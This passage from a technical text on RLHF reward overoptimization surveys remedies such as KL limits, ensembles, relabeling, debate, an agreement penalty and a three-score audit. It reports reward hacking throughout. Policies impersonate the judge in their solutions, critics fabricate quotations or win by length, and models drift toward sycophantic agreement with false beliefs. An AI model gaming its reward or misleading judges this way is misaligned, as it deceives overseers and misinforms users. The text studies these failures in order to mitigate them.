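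The easiest remedy for the proxy–gold gap is to optimize less, by setting a KL budget or stopping early. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control "a last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage from a flawed reward without correcting the flaw. The paper adds that some recent large-scale training omits the KL penalty, in one case using rule-based rewards instead of a learned reward model.

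Developers can also periodically reset the KL penalty's reference point, so that it measures distance from a recent version of the policy instead of the original. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, this gave better gold scores than either a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time.

The gold-model experiments showed that larger reward models and more comparisons raise the peak gold score. Determining which of two reward models is better is harder. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that scores on existing reward-model benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of policies optimized against those models. They recommend testing on many comparisons, using answers from a variety of models and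 pairing answers that differ in little besides correctness. They also warn against choosing a benchmark purely for how well it predicts overoptimization, because the designs that predicted it best were worse at predicting some other results.

In an ensemble, several reward models score each answer, so an answer can't get a high score by exploiting the quirks of just one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this with a gold model. Using the lowest score in the ensemble removed overoptimization under best-of-n, and also under PPO when combined with a small KL penalty. But *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that some reward hacking remains because all the models in an ensemble make similar errors.

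Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic. If J models each have error variance σ², and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average score is

σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5σ². Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores can't reveal the shared part of the error. If an answer's true quality were one point lower and every model overrated it by one point more, the scores would be the same. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against an ensemble of evaluators improved at first, but then its accuracy on grade-school math problems fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

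### What fresh labels buy

Developers can also fit a new reward model at intervals to fresh comparisons of the policy's answers. Gao and colleagues based their formula for repeated labeling on their reinforcement learning curve. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and the same curve describes every round. One round covers a distance of d/k and gains

(d/k) · [α − β log(d/k)]

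Multiplying by k gives the total:

R = d[α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term, βd log k, is the gain from relabeling. The formula also implies that k rounds can reach k times the single-round peak, because each round can stop at its own peak. This applies only while the rounds are long enough for the formula to hold.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model as the labeler. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far. Averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds was not significantly better than using the latest one.

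Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was also safest. Policies that continued from the end of the previous round, as the formula assumes, had trouble recovering from earlier overoptimization. This isn't a clean test of the formula, because each round ran for a fixed 6,000 steps, which was long enough in the first round for the gold score to fall below its starting value.

With human labelers, R measures approval, so βd log k is a gain in H. In the earlier illustration with α = 1, β = 0.5 and d ≈ 2.7, four rounds add about 1.9 standard deviations of approval. In world 1, where appeal was unrelated to quality, true quality rose by 0.45 standard deviations for each standard deviation of approval. In world 2, where worse answers were more appealing, it fell by the same amount. If those relationships held over the whole distance, relabeling would come with a rise in true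 quality of 0.84 standard deviations in world 1 and an equal fall in world 2.

### Giving raters time and evidence

Raters who miss errors because they are rushed need more time, which costs money. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes for a passage that takes about fifteen to read. If a developer paid for fifteen minutes per comparison instead of three, a budget for 30,000 comparisons would buy only 6,000. Under the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, that would reduce the achievable gain by about 8%, or more if old comparisons carry over poorly to new prompts. Giving up four-fifths of the comparisons could therefore be worthwhile if the extra time removes a mistake that most raters share. Wen and colleagues kept the time limit fixed, so we can't tell from their study how many mistakes more time would remove.

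Raters also need access to the source material, as does the reward model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which an adviser argued for one answer, and many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A rater who can search the source doesn't depend on what the adviser quotes.

When the task allows it, developers can replace ordinary raters with experts or automatic checks. Wen and colleagues used the full test suite instead of raters in a control run on programming, with good results. But an automatic check covers only what its designers thought to check. For instance, a math policy rewarded for the correct final answer can still reach it by faulty reasoning.

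### Critiques and debate

An AI model can also help a rater by pointing out possible flaws in an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which such critiques helped people find errors in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented errors. The paper's own experiments used AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. A stronger model wrote an answer and defended it to a weaker judge, alone or with a critic that could agree or disagree.

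In three of the five model pairings, adding the critic lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while judges rejected right answers about as often as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so developers could skip the later rounds when labeling. In the other two pairings, the critic didn't change the judge's overall performance. There, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked less of the work itself once it had a critique to read. In one of those pairings, the judge checked the work itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and in 16–31% with one.

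In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing a single adviser, who was assigned the wrong answer half the time, left accuracy about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Weighted voting among several judges gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

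These gains are useful, but judges who read a debate still chose the wrong answer 42% of the time. Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but they report a p-value of 1.0 for that rise, so it may be due to chance. Results for AI judges were mixed. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was just short of statistical significance.

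An earlier experiment with human judges found a similar difference. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The single adviser did the most harm when it contradicted people with mainstream beliefs, whose accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which stronger advisers made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often. Ordinary RLHF resembles the single-adviser setup because raters see only the policy's case for its answer. But these experiments probably exaggerate the harm, since they assigned the adviser a wrong answer half the time and ordinary RLHF does not.

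Unlike those studies, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on the judge's verdicts. The tasks were math problems, and a weaker AI judge took the place of human raters. In the baseline, the judge read the policy's solution and decided whether to reward it. In the debate version, the same policy also learned to write critiques, which earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

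| Training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct final answer | 77.3% |

The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. With the judge alone, accuracy declined while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak.

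Debate training also gave the critic a reason to mislead the judge. Without a word limit, critics won nearly every time by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations from the solutions they were criticizing. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A limit of 150 words is useful, but it can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. The researchers also had the judge compare two solutions, much as raters do in RLHF, and the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline.

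### A penalty for agreement

Developers who know which bias their raters have can correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting an amount λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. In the earlier notation, s is the tilt strength, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. The penalty multiplies m₁ by e^(−sλ). Agreement stays at its original share when the two averages are equal, which gives

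λ = (1/s) · log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed and λ is zero. In the example where agreement earned 1 and correction earned 0, λ is 1 at every tilt strength, and agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 90% at s = 3. Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalized policy is the closest in KL divergence to the policy RLHF would otherwise produce, among all policies that don't increase agreement. Because calculating λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, they also derive a single penalty that prevents agreement from increasing on average.

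The method requires an agreement detector, and it must apply only when the user's belief is false, or it would also penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, perhaps because the agreement is implied. With λ = 1 and s = 3, actual agreement rises from 30% to 55% because the missed answers keep their full reward, while detected agreement falls from 27% to 17%. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that training may exploit a detector's errors. They didn't test the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

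### When one remedy works against another

A reward model that fits raters better also fits their mistakes better. Suppose that 60% of the time, raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it, but an inaccurate reward model predicts only 55%. If the policy initially agrees with the false belief in 30% of its answers, optimization at s = 3 raises that share to 44%. Improving the reward model until it correctly predicts 60% closes the proxy–gold gap, but the same optimization then raises the share to 59%, so the policy misinforms more users.

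Remedies for the rater–truth gap can widen the proxy–gold gap. If raters spend longer on each judgment, they produce fewer comparisons for training the reward model. If they check answers against evidence that isn't in the reward model's input, the model can't predict the resulting labels from that input. Stopping training early limits the growth of both gaps, but correctness may already have fallen by the time approval peaks.

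### An audit with three scores

To find out which gap is growing, developers can measure P, H and T on the same answers at several levels of optimization. Kenton and colleagues followed this pattern with an AI judge, tracking the reward, the judge's ability to recognize correct answers, and the policy's accuracy throughout training. An audit with people could work as follows:

1. Choose questions that resemble the policy's real work and have answers that experts or reliable tests can establish. Keep those answers out of training.
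2. Save the policy before training and at several points during it, and have each version answer the same questions.
3. Record the reward for each answer, converted to a predicted approval rate so that it can be compared with H.
4. Have ordinary raters judge the answers under their usual time limit, without knowing which version wrote them or seeing the same question twice.
5. Establish T separately, without using the raters' verdicts.

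If the reward model's scores rise while human raters' approval doesn't, the reward model needs attention. If scores and approval both rise while the actual quality of the answers doesn't, raters are approving more answers that don't deserve it. A developer who measured only scores and approval would mistake this second pattern for success.

For example, suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions before and after training and gets 500 right each time:

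| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Wrong answers approved | 200 of 500 | 325 of 500 |
| Approval rate (H) | 60% | 72.5% |
| Correctness (T) | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 65% |
| Approved answers that are correct | 67% | 55% |

Approval has risen by 12.5 points with no improvement in correctness, because raters approve 125 more wrong answers. If the reward model predicted 60% approval before training and 75% after, the gap between predicted and actual approval (P − H) has grown by only 2.5 points, while the gap between actual approval and correctness (H − T) has grown by 12.5. Better raters would therefore help this developer more than a better reward model.

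With 500 wrong answers in each group, the increase in the false positive rate is about eight standard errors if the judgments are independent. A 5-point increase would be 1.6 standard errors, so detecting smaller effects requires a larger audit. Developers should also report the number of wrong answers that raters approve, since that number can fall while the false positive rate rises.

Errors in T also affect the results. If a random tenth of the correctness labels in the example were wrong, the measured false positive rate would rise from 44% to 66.5% instead of from 40% to 65%. The problem would still be visible despite these random errors, but mistakes that experts share with the raters would hide part of it. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in a single quality standard looks like an error shared by all the evaluators, and that comparing two independent standards can remove this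 effect. They suggest using different kinds of standards, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge.

The audit's main limit is that it needs tasks where someone can establish the truth. The worry about misled raters is greatest where that is impractical, as with a long research report or advice whose effects take years to appear. Researchers can get closer to these cases by choosing questions that experts can answer but the raters can't, an approach known as sandwiching. They still must assume that raters make similar mistakes on questions that the experts can't answer either. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but wrong arguments may be much harder for an AI judge to recognize outside mathematics. If the same is true of people, an audit on checkable questions will underestimate how often they approve wrong answers elsewhere.
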